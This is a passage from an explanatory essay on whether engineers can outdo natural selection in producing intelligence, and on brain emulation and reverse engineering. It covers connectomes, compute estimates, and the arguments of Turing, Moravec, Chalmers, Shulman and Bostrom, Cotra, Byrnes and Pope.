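# Evolution as a precedent for machine intelligence, and reverse engineering the brain as a route to AI

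## Evolution, brains and computer search: the background

Human intelligence arose without a designer, through natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Two debates about artificial intelligence (AI) start from that fact. The first is whether engineers, searching deliberately with computers, can outdo natural selection at producing intelligence. The second is whether engineers could reach AI by copying a brain neuron by neuron, or by reverse engineering it, which means working out how the brain does what it does and rebuilding the method in another form.

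Views about evolution affect the case for reverse engineering the brain. Someone who thinks evolution needed enormous luck to produce a human mind has a reason to copy the brain, since copying it avoids the search for a working design. That reason is weaker for someone who thinks the search would take little computing power.

### Natural selection and two kinds of computer search

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring tend to inherit their parents' variations, and that some variations lead to more surviving offspring than others. Suppose a species of bird drinks nectar from flowers 30 mm deep, and its beaks average 20 mm. Chicks resemble their parents, though not exactly, so some grow beaks of 19 mm and some of 22 mm. The birds with 22 mm beaks reach a little more nectar and raise a few more chicks, which tend to inherit the longer beak. Over many generations, the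 average beak length rises towards 30 mm, beyond which extra length brings no further benefit.

This process can fairly be called a search through possible beaks, although no part of it contains 30 mm as a goal. A 22 mm beak spreads because of the nectar it brings in this season, not because it is a step towards 30 mm. Now suppose there is also a much richer kind of flower, 50 mm deep, and that a 40 mm beak is clumsy in the shallow flowers and too short for the deep ones. The birds stay at 30 mm, because each small step towards the better beak would leave them with fewer chicks, and selection does not favour a change that reduces offspring now, even if it would lead to more later. Selection also acts on beaks only through the number of surviving offspring, which disease, hawks and weather affect too. Likewise, intelligence spreads only where it adds more offspring than are lost through growing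 and feeding a larger brain.

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that follows the same pattern. It makes varied copies of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats. To find the beak this way, a programmer writes a fitness function, the test that decides which candidates the program keeps. Here, numbers closer to 30 score higher. The program starts at 20 and makes four copies with random changes, say 18, 19, 21 and 23. It keeps 23, drops the rest and makes four copies of that, say 21, 22, 24 and 26. It keeps 26, and within a few more rounds it is at or near 30. A person chose the test this time, the program applies it without noise, and a generation takes a tiny fraction of a second. The changes are still random, and in both rounds shown here half of the copies moved away from 30.

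Gradient descent avoids the waste of failed copies by computing which small change would reduce the error and then making that change. If x is the beak length in millimetres and the error is (x − 30)², calculus gives the slope of the error as 2(x − 30), which is −20 at x = 20. The slope is negative, so raising x lowers the error. Each step subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope from x. With a fraction of one tenth, the first step moves x from 20 to 22. The slope at 22 is −16, so the second step moves x to 23.6, and the third moves it to 24.88. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 30, and after twenty steps the gap is about a tenth of a millimetre.

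The saving is trivial for a single number, but it matters for a neural network. This is a program made of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large one has billions of them. Gradient descent computes a direction for every parameter in one pass, while an evolutionary algorithm measures only whether a whole altered copy scored better or worse. But gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the parameters change, whereas an evolutionary algorithm can work with any score. Gradient descent can also stall, much as the birds did at 30 mm, because the slope describes only how the error changes near the current parameter values. Engineers use gradient descent to train language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. These models are usually trained further by reinforcement, which makes outputs that score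 well more likely.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Many neurons send signals as spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on the next, usually by releasing a chemical. At some junctions, called gap junctions, electrical current flows directly between the cells.

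A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Because the tissue is dead, the map shows the neurons' wiring but not their activity. To record activity, researchers need a living animal. They can insert electrodes, which time each spike to the millisecond but reach relatively few cells, or use fluorescent indicators that brighten with a neuron's activity. The indicators cover far more cells but are often too slow to separate one spike from the next.

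The first connectome was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. According to *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, the biologist Sydney Brenner and his colleagues took up the worm in the 1960s partly because an animal so small gave them a reasonable chance of finishing the job by hand. The tally in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* is 302 neurons for the adult hermaphrodite, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. (Writers often round the 302 to 300.)

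*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the male's entire central nervous system, both brain and nerve cord.

No one has a connectome of a whole mouse or human brain, and even the neuron counts are less certain than the usual figures suggest. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in one laboratory strain of mouse, while earlier researchers using the same method found about 70 million in another strain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the standard human figure of 86 billion to a study of four men's brains, and calculated that such a small sample can only place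 the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference between the two studies.

This uncertainty hardly matters for comparing species. The usual unit for such comparisons is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. The fly has roughly 460 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse some 400 to 500 times as many as the fly, and the human more than a thousand times as many as the mouse. The human and worm counts therefore differ by more than eight orders of magnitude, while Goriely's whole range, from 61 to 99 billion, covers less than a factor of two.

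### Amounts and rates of computation

Arguments about evolution and about copying the brain both depend on how much computing is needed, and the units are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP is a total amount, like a distance, while FLOP/s is the number of operations done per second, which is a rate, like a speed.

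Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of one mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s to run in real time, and that a whole mouse brain at that level of simplification needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) operations per second. At that rate, the whole-brain model would perform about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day and more than 6 × 10²¹ in two years. A computer ten times slower could perform the same two-year total in twenty years. We therefore can't infer how many operations went into producing a brain from a claim that a machine "matches" it in FLOP/s. Estimates of the computation behind evolution are totals, calculated by multiplying a rate for each nervous system by the number of nervous systems and the time for which they ran.

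Any such figure also depends on what the modeller leaves out. The mouse estimate treats each neuron as a single point or as five connected compartments. Simulating the chemistry inside each cell would take much more computing power, and researchers still disagree about whether a model needs that detail.

### Simulation and emulation

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for copying brains, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, though the words are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, but its internal workings need not match the system's. An emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail.

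Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. This is an argument from principle rather than an experimental result, but the principle is hard to fault. Simulation and emulation might be impossible to tell apart on topics that the diary covers, but they differ on questions that go beyond it.

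Max Schons, who led the project, suggests in the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models in general are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

A whole brain emulation covers nearly all the neurons of one brain, though "nearly all" has no settled meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the neurons, while the project's website, *Research Report*, has a threshold of 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. An emulation's accuracy is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions match the living brain. Reverse engineering has a different standard of success, because a machine can use the brain's methods without matching any particular brain or containing anything that corresponds to an individual neuron.

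### Turing's child machine

The comparison between evolution and the building of intelligent machines is as old as the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether machines can think, in which he proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation. Towards the end he considered how to build such a machine, and guessed that a program able to do well in the test would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could just about finish it if they discarded nothing. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

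Turing's alternative was to program the mind of a child and educate it. He thought an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare.

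Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer should be able to judge a design sooner. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations, and someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of the kind of change that would fix it.

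The argument depends on tracing the cause of a fault, which makes it less secure than it looks. In the same paper, Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and that would make faults hard to diagnose. Gradient descent, which he did not describe, partly solves this problem by assigning a share of the error to each parameter. No person has to understand the network for this to work. But gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a design that engineers have already chosen, so it resembles the education in his scheme at least as much as it resembles the search for a better child.

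Turing wrote only that one may "hope" for a process faster than evolution, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also thought that random trial was probably better than a systematic search when many solutions would do, and he noted that evolution uses random trial too.

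### Four positions

Some argue that engineers can repeat what evolution did. Evolution produced human intelligence without aim or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should manage it in far less time. Opponents argue that engineers build AI by such different means that the history of life is little guide to whether they will succeed or how soon. Advocates of whole brain emulation want to copy the entire brain, and expect a sufficiently detailed copy to be intelligent even if nobody understands why. Others would copy only the principles by which the brain works.

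## The case that engineers can do what evolution did, and faster

Turing only hoped that an experimenter could outpace natural selection. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, writing later, were more confident. They reached similar conclusions about evolution but disagreed about what had been holding AI back.

### Moravec's analogy with flight

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and in his view engineers had far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. He thought intelligent animals likewise show that intelligent machines are possible, especially since some of these animals, such as octopuses and crows, are only distantly related to us. Evolution made them all with limited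 time and materials, so he argued that their existence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order."

Moravec also used the analogy to explain why AI had progressed slowly. He thought AI researchers had too little computing power for their task, just as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight. He put the shortfall at a factor of about a million and believed the electronics industry could close it within a decade. With enough computing power, engineers could build clumsy machines that worked and then improve them, which he expected to be much quicker than working out an ideal design in advance.

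John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers might manage it with the right program. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this false and proposed a check. By Moravec's own figures, an existing computer should be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model in about nine hours, so anyone who had the program could run it on a single picture and wait. This is a good reply, because a slow computer running the right program still gets the right answer eventually.

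Moravec also argued that engineers should be faster than evolution. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes, but people can predict how simple things will turn out without trying them, and they can share what they learn. They can also build in stages, which greatly reduces the search. A machine with twelve parts and ten options for each part has a trillion possible designs. An engineer who first settles four components of three parts each has only a thousand options to try per component, or four thousand in all. The finished machine will probably be less efficient than the best of the trillion, but the engineer will have it much sooner. As Moravec pointed out, evolution also builds in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells and organs. Building in stages therefore doesn't by itself make engineers faster than evolution.

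Moravec (2000) later estimated the difference in speed. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* compares the largest nervous systems of each era with the memory of large computers. Wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons lived more than 570 million years ago, and humans have about 100 billion neurons. Computers had a few hundred bits of memory around 1940, and Moravec expected 100 billion bits to be standard by about 2005. Nervous systems took some 570 million years to grow by this much and computers took 65, so computer capacity grew almost nine million times faster. Moravec rounded this to ten million.

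This compares only sizes. A computer with 100 billion bits of empty memory can't do anything clever, and the figure doesn't include the time it takes to find something worth storing there. Moravec answered that robot builders could retrace the evolution of vertebrates in small steps, using more powerful computers at each step. He thought this path needed "no great theories or insights", since natural intelligence had also evolved in small steps, each of which produced a viable animal.

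Moravec's forecasts allow a rough test of whether computing power was the bottleneck. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, started from the retina, whose work he judged equal to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put its work at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In a paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. By his own measure, that was a good forecast. If we count an instruction as one FLOP, two of Nvidia's V100 graphics chips, introduced in 2017, deliver about that much. But in 2000 he also expected that by about 2010 there would be robots with 5,000 MIPS that could do almost any simple chore. Ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot. The power had arrived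 on schedule without the ability, much as McCarthy had warned. Kirkus Reviews, in a notice of the 1988 book *Mind Children*, quotes Moravec's boldest forecast, that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. That forecast remains open until 2038.

### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in a form that makes it easier to see what an opponent has to deny:

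1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He allowed that something might prevent it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. His conclusion is therefore much more modest than Moravec's.

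He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. Humans have both, so in principle they should be able to produce the same thing much faster. He saw that an opponent could answer that evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. So he added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The first premise then claims that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means and without extraordinary luck.

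The change makes the second premise easier to defend, but it moves the doubt about luck to the first. Someone who thinks Earth was one success among a vast number of failures can now accept the second premise and reject the first. Chalmers still found the first premise plausible, though he claimed only a prima facie case for the conclusion. He acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and unlike Moravec he thought the biggest obstacle was finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, that is, by 2040, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

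### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

"Engineers can do what evolution did" could mean that engineers will find some way of making intelligence, or it could mean that they will run evolution itself on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the two because they need different support. They called the first the argument from problem difficulty:

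1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it is not hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine as intelligent as a human.
4. If engineers do not find this extremely difficult, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

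"Not hard" here means roughly that most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence. One objection to the second premise is that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth, so if the second also holds, the argument depends only on the third.

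Intelligence could be "not hard" for evolution, in the sense that a billion years of trials on an entire planet would usually find it, and still be too hard for an engineer who can run only a thousand trials. The third premise therefore holds only if engineers get far more out of each trial on this particular problem than evolution did. But whether engineers are clever enough to solve this problem is what the argument was supposed to establish, so assuming it begs the question. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that support for the premise has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, for instance from AI researchers' record of finding new methods.

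They add that too much optimism about engineers also undermines the argument. If engineers could be expected to solve even problems that blind evolution can't, it wouldn't matter whether this one was easy for evolution to solve. The evolutionary premise is useful only to people who think engineers can probably do what evolution could but aren't sure they could do more.

The second argument replaces the appeal to cleverness with an appeal to computing power. Shulman and Bostrom call it the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises and continues:

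3. Before long, we will be able to run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to match, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.
4. So before long we will be able to produce systems with human-level intelligence by running these algorithms.

This approach requires no new idea about intelligence, and one can at least try to check the new third premise by calculation. Shulman and Bostrom found that even another century of hardware growth at the historical rate would not provide enough computing power to simply repeat evolution. The premise is plausible only if engineers can make the search far more efficient than natural selection did. Without an estimate of that gain in efficiency, they wrote, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. Both arguments therefore need evidence that engineers search better than evolution.

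### Where natural selection wastes effort

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. They think an engineer using evolutionary algorithms could avoid these inefficiencies fairly easily, which gives them reason to expect that the engineer's search would take much less computation than evolution's.

A cleverer animal doesn't always leave more offspring. Its brain needs more food, it may take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, few live long enough to benefit much from learning. A mutation that improves intelligence may therefore spread slowly or disappear, which also holds back later improvements that depend on it. An engineer can instead keep whichever candidates reason best and ignore their other traits.

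Much of the selection in our past was also for traits other than intelligence that a computer doesn't need. Evolution had to produce the molecules that supply cells with energy, whereas an engineer can run a computer on electricity. Animals also had to keep evolving defenses against parasites, which kept adapting to those defenses, just to stay alive.

Natural selection can also get stuck, as it did with the birds' beaks at 30 mm. An engineer who notices that the candidates have stopped improving can let the program explore more widely for a while, even if many of the new candidates score worse at first. Engineers can also design the tests so that every small gain in ability raises the score slightly. In nature, an animal might need several improvements together before any of them helped it survive.

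A mutation that always kills the embryo will keep turning up, because natural selection keeps no record of what has failed. A program can record that a change failed and never try it again. If it finds that changes to one part of a design nearly always do harm and changes to another part often help, it can change the second part more often.

Each test may also take less computing power. Evolution in effect tests an animal over its whole life, while engineers might learn enough about a candidate from a short abstract puzzle. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one most like nature. That seems reasonable, although they offer no experiment to support it. A sceptic could object that general intelligence only develops in a world as rich as the real one, which would take far more computing power to simulate.

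Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all we know, all this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a factor of anywhere from a hundred thousand to ten trillion trillion. Multiplying separate estimates of each saving wouldn't settle the figure, because the savings overlap. For example, the saving from selecting only for intelligence already includes the saving from not selecting for immunity.

### When a designer can expect to do better

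An engineer with these advantages might still do worse than evolution. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a way to judge when a designer can expect to improve on evolution. They were writing about human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, and began by asking why, if a change would be an improvement, evolution has not already made it. If nobody has a good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accepted three kinds of answer.

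One reason engineers might improve on evolution's designs is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so a brain that needed even more was dangerous when food was scarce. Today most people in rich countries could easily get the extra food. Another reason is that we want something different from what evolution selects for. Contraception, for example, reduces the number of offspring, and people value it for that reason.

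The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't make the change. Some materials are out of its reach, so no animal has a titanium skeleton, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips to assist the brain. Sometimes there hasn't been enough time. Evolution can also get stuck when each small step towards an improvement makes things worse, which may be why we still have an appendix. Our ancestors would probably have been better off without one. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once, but evolution would have had to shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

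All three answers seem to fit AI. A computer has plenty of electricity, its makers want it to reason rather than reproduce, and it runs on silicon. But Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about changes to a system that evolution had already built, and they stressed that this takes much less skill than building one. They compared it to fitting new wheels to a car. Building an AI from scratch is more like designing and making the whole car. So their account gives good reasons to think that the human brain isn't the best possible design for our purposes, but much weaker reasons to think that we can build a rival. They were cautious even about enhancement, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeated the warning that attempts to improve evolved systems often fail or backfire when we understand those systems poorly.

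### How human devices compare with evolved ones

Devices that do the same job as something in nature give us some outside evidence about engineers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made rough estimates for several of them. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and nine flying machines in more detail. The last two rows below come from AI Impacts, and the others from Christiano.

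| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy for the same work | Kidneys better, by a few hundred times |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy for the same work | Heart better, by 10 to 100 times |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | Operations per second per watt | Brain better, by 10 to 100 times |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for the power used | Eye better, by about 1,000 times or more |
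| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | Panel better, by up to about 10 times |
| Solar power station | Fast-growing water plants | Time to repay the cost of building it, in energy | Plants better, by about 8,000 times |
| Boeing 747-400 | Wandering albatross | Weight times distance, per unit of energy | Albatross better, by 2 to 8 times |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | Monarch butterfly | Distance per unit of energy | Butterfly better, by 3,000 to 20,000 times |

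Biology outperforms human engineering in every row except one. Christiano's overall impression was that human devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the performance gap to be larger and less regular.

Some of these figures are little better than guesses. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. Christiano had no measurement for the kidneys, so he guessed half a watt from their share of the body's weight. But Bostrom and Sandberg report that the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of the body's resting energy, so the kidneys probably use much more than their share by weight, which would make the true gap smaller. For the solar power station,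 Christiano converted its price into energy at the market rate for electricity, but the price covers wages and profits as well as energy.

The flight figures are firmer, but they depend heavily on the choice of measure. The butterfly flies at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, according to *Flights of wonder*, a post about the AI Impacts results. Most of its advantage over the model aeroplane comes from weighing almost nothing. On a measure that accounts for weight, several of the machines, including the 747, are more efficient than the butterfly, and the albatross is the only animal in the comparison that beats them all. On AI Impacts' middle estimates, machines improved from about a fiftieth of the albatross's efficiency with the Wright Flyer of 1903 to more than a quarter with the 747-400. But factors other than efficiency also shaped both the animals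 and the machines, and AI Impacts treats the results as weak evidence of what either evolution or engineers could achieve.

Moravec presumably meant that aeroplanes surpassed birds in speed and in the loads they carry, which they did, though they used more energy for each kilogram they moved. This inefficiency hardly matters to whether engineers can build something at all, since a wasteful aeroplane still flies and a wasteful dialysis machine still keeps the patient alive. An AI that needed a thousand times the brain's energy would be expensive, but it would show that engineers could build one.

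A more serious problem is that the table includes only jobs that engineers have learned to do, since nobody can work out the efficiency of a machine that doesn't exist. Christiano left out most of the liver's functions because scientists don't understand them well enough to copy, and he worried that the comparison might tend to omit the hardest things biology does for the same reason. If intelligence is also too poorly understood to copy, the table makes engineers' prospects look better than they are. The table also compares finished products, so it doesn't show how long engineers would need to find a design.

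### Cotra's use of the comparison

These estimates were later used in AI forecasting. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report estimating how much computation it would take to train AI with transformative effects. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes how she adjusted her estimates by factors of between about 10 and 1,000 to allow for the greater efficiency of biological systems. She credited her chart of natural and artificial devices to Danny Hernandez, who had drawn on Christiano's research. One resulting estimate was that AI algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, meaning that a program would need roughly 300 times as much computation as a brain to do the same work.

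In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a flaw in this step, and Scott Alexander quoted him in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. The estimate was supposed to describe the machine learning algorithms of 2020, but it relied on comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels, which have very little to do with machine learning. Most of the comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, however much the algorithms had changed. Alexander asked whether everyone who had discussed the report had missed this.

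The objection seems right. The comparison between chips and brains changes over time, since Christiano estimates that a V100 does about a thousand times more computing per watt than a processor from 2000. But that is progress in hardware, and Cotra's estimate was about algorithms. She also compared AI programs with animals that have similar computing power, though, and settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude instead of 2.5. That comparison does depend on how good the algorithms of the day were, although it requires a subjective judgment about whether, for example, a program that plays a video game is as impressive as a honeybee.

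## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison for how AI is built

Moravec, Chalmers, and Shulman and Bostrom all treat evolution and engineering as two attempts to produce intelligence, and ask how much better engineering can do. Several AI researchers think this comparison is wrong, because the people who build AI aren't searching for a mind the way evolution did. They conclude that we can learn little about what engineers will need from the time and luck that evolution needed. They disagree, though, about which part of AI development, if any, we should compare with evolution.

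### Byrnes's objection

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) disputes the idea that engineers will create artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution created the brain. AGI means AI about as capable and versatile as a person. Byrnes distinguishes between inner and outer algorithms. When a program learns to play the video game Pac-Man, the inner algorithm chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and the outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, keeps adjusting the inner one so that it plays better. In evolution, the inner algorithm is the brain, which turns what an animal senses into actions. The outer algorithm is natural selection, which alters the brain by altering the genome, an organism's complete set of DNA. If AGI were developed in the same way, engineers would run an outer algorithm until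 it produced a mind.

Byrnes thinks AGI is unlikely to be developed by a process analogous to evolution, and he defines the analogy by three features. First, an outer algorithm automatically searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design, so the programmers may have no idea how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer one running. Humans have this last feature, since they can answer a hard question without waiting for natural selection to act. Byrnes argues only that AGI won't have all three features together. He thinks it quite plausible, for example, that engineers will use automated search to choose the number of layers in a network they designed themselves.

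He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write. Running that code to train a system then corresponds to a person learning over a lifetime, and the trained system corresponds to an adult. This comparison leaves out natural selection because the engineers do its work.

If Byrnes is right, Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolutionary algorithms loses most of its relevance. Nobody will run the search, so the amount of computation it would need is no guide to when AI will arrive. Byrnes still expects people to design a suitable learning algorithm, perhaps one that shares some principles with the brain's. AI would therefore look no harder to build, but we would lose a reason for confidence that didn't depend on how clever the engineers were.

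### Why Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm

Byrnes starts with earlier inventions that borrowed from nature. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built something, tested it and changed it. They didn't run many generations of simulated fliers and keep the best. The Wright brothers also took ideas from soaring birds. Researchers working on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular position.

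Moravec also appealed to flight, but to show that a machine could do what birds do. Byrnes uses it to show that engineers took a different route from evolution, and both can be right. But machine learning already relies on enormous automated searches, and the Wright brothers didn't use them, so the history of aircraft is a fairly weak guide to how AI is built.

The history of machine learning is more relevant. Byrnes points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Even for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, people wrote all of the unusually complicated learning algorithm except perhaps the values of some settings.

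Engineers let a search design a program that labels photographs, but they write the learning algorithm that conducts the search themselves. Byrnes argues that automated search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture such things as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search because a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and people can write them because their principles are fairly simple, for instance that things seen before will probably appear again.

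The length of a run matters especially if the search is to resemble evolution. Each human starts life knowing almost nothing about the world and spends years learning. A search that copied this would have to let every candidate learn from scratch before evaluating it. Byrnes guesses that this learning would take an early system at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year.

Suppose each round takes a month. In ten years, a team could run 120 rounds one after another. If each round tests a thousand candidates and keeps the best, that choice supplies at most about ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one candidate in a thousand. The project would yield at most about 1,200 bits, the equivalent of 150 characters of text. That might be enough to tune the settings of an existing design, but not to specify a complicated new learning algorithm.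 Byrnes put the yield at only dozens of bits. He also thought programmers would never simply wait, but would look at each result, work out what had gone wrong and rewrite the code.

This calculation depends heavily on each test taking a month. Shulman and Bostrom thought a short puzzle might be enough to judge a candidate, and if each test took one minute, the same ten years would allow more than five million rounds. Byrnes's argument therefore relies on his assumption that a candidate must build up a broad understanding of the world before anyone can tell how good it is.

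A team could try to save time by carrying knowledge over from one candidate to the next, or by writing the initial knowledge by hand. But Byrnes argues that people would then have to design how the system stores its knowledge. That would fix much of how the system works, so the search would again only be adjusting a human design.

The remaining possibility is that the outer algorithm produces a system that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning by itself. Byrnes calls this probably the weakest link in this part of his argument. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, partly fit this description. It had gained knowledge from training, and it could also work some things out from the text it was given, although nobody had written a procedure for doing so. Byrnes doubted that it could keep extending its knowledge without further training, if only because it could take in a limited amount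 of text at once.

He also saw a conflict in how engineers would train such a system. If they reward it for answering questions about a biology textbook, it can succeed either by learning from the book during the test or by using knowledge already built in by training. The more knowledge is built in, the less the system gains from being able to learn. Evolution avoided this conflict because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so brains had to learn. Byrnes also thought it unlikely that engineers would solve the central problem of AGI twice, first in the training procedure they wrote and again in a learning procedure they didn't understand. He expected them to leave the training procedure running while people used the system.

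So far, developers have mostly not done this. They still train a language model, fix its parameters and release it, and later models have become much better than GPT-3 at working things out from the text they are given. Byrnes may still be right about AGI, but progress so far has come largely from the approach he doubted.

His final argument is that automated search could produce a much slower AGI than human design would. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. If it needs to sort a list and its designers didn't foresee this, training may find a way to sort by multiplying tables. An ordinary sorting program would be much faster because it can use the chip's built-in ability to compare two numbers. Byrnes thinks an AGI needs many different kinds of calculation, so the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude. He gives no measurements, and engineers can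 reduce the slowdown by choosing a network whose operations suit the chip. Even a large slowdown would only give human designers an advantage, and automated search could still produce an AGI.

### What in AI training corresponds to evolution

In Byrnes's analogy, engineers correspond to evolution, and training corresponds to learning over a lifetime. The AI researcher Quintin Pope also thinks training is more like a person's lifetime than like evolution, but he thinks nothing in AI development works as evolution did. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to a prediction that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

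Pope attributes the human leap to our ability to pass on what we learn. Without that ability, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, some of those updates began to accumulate. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

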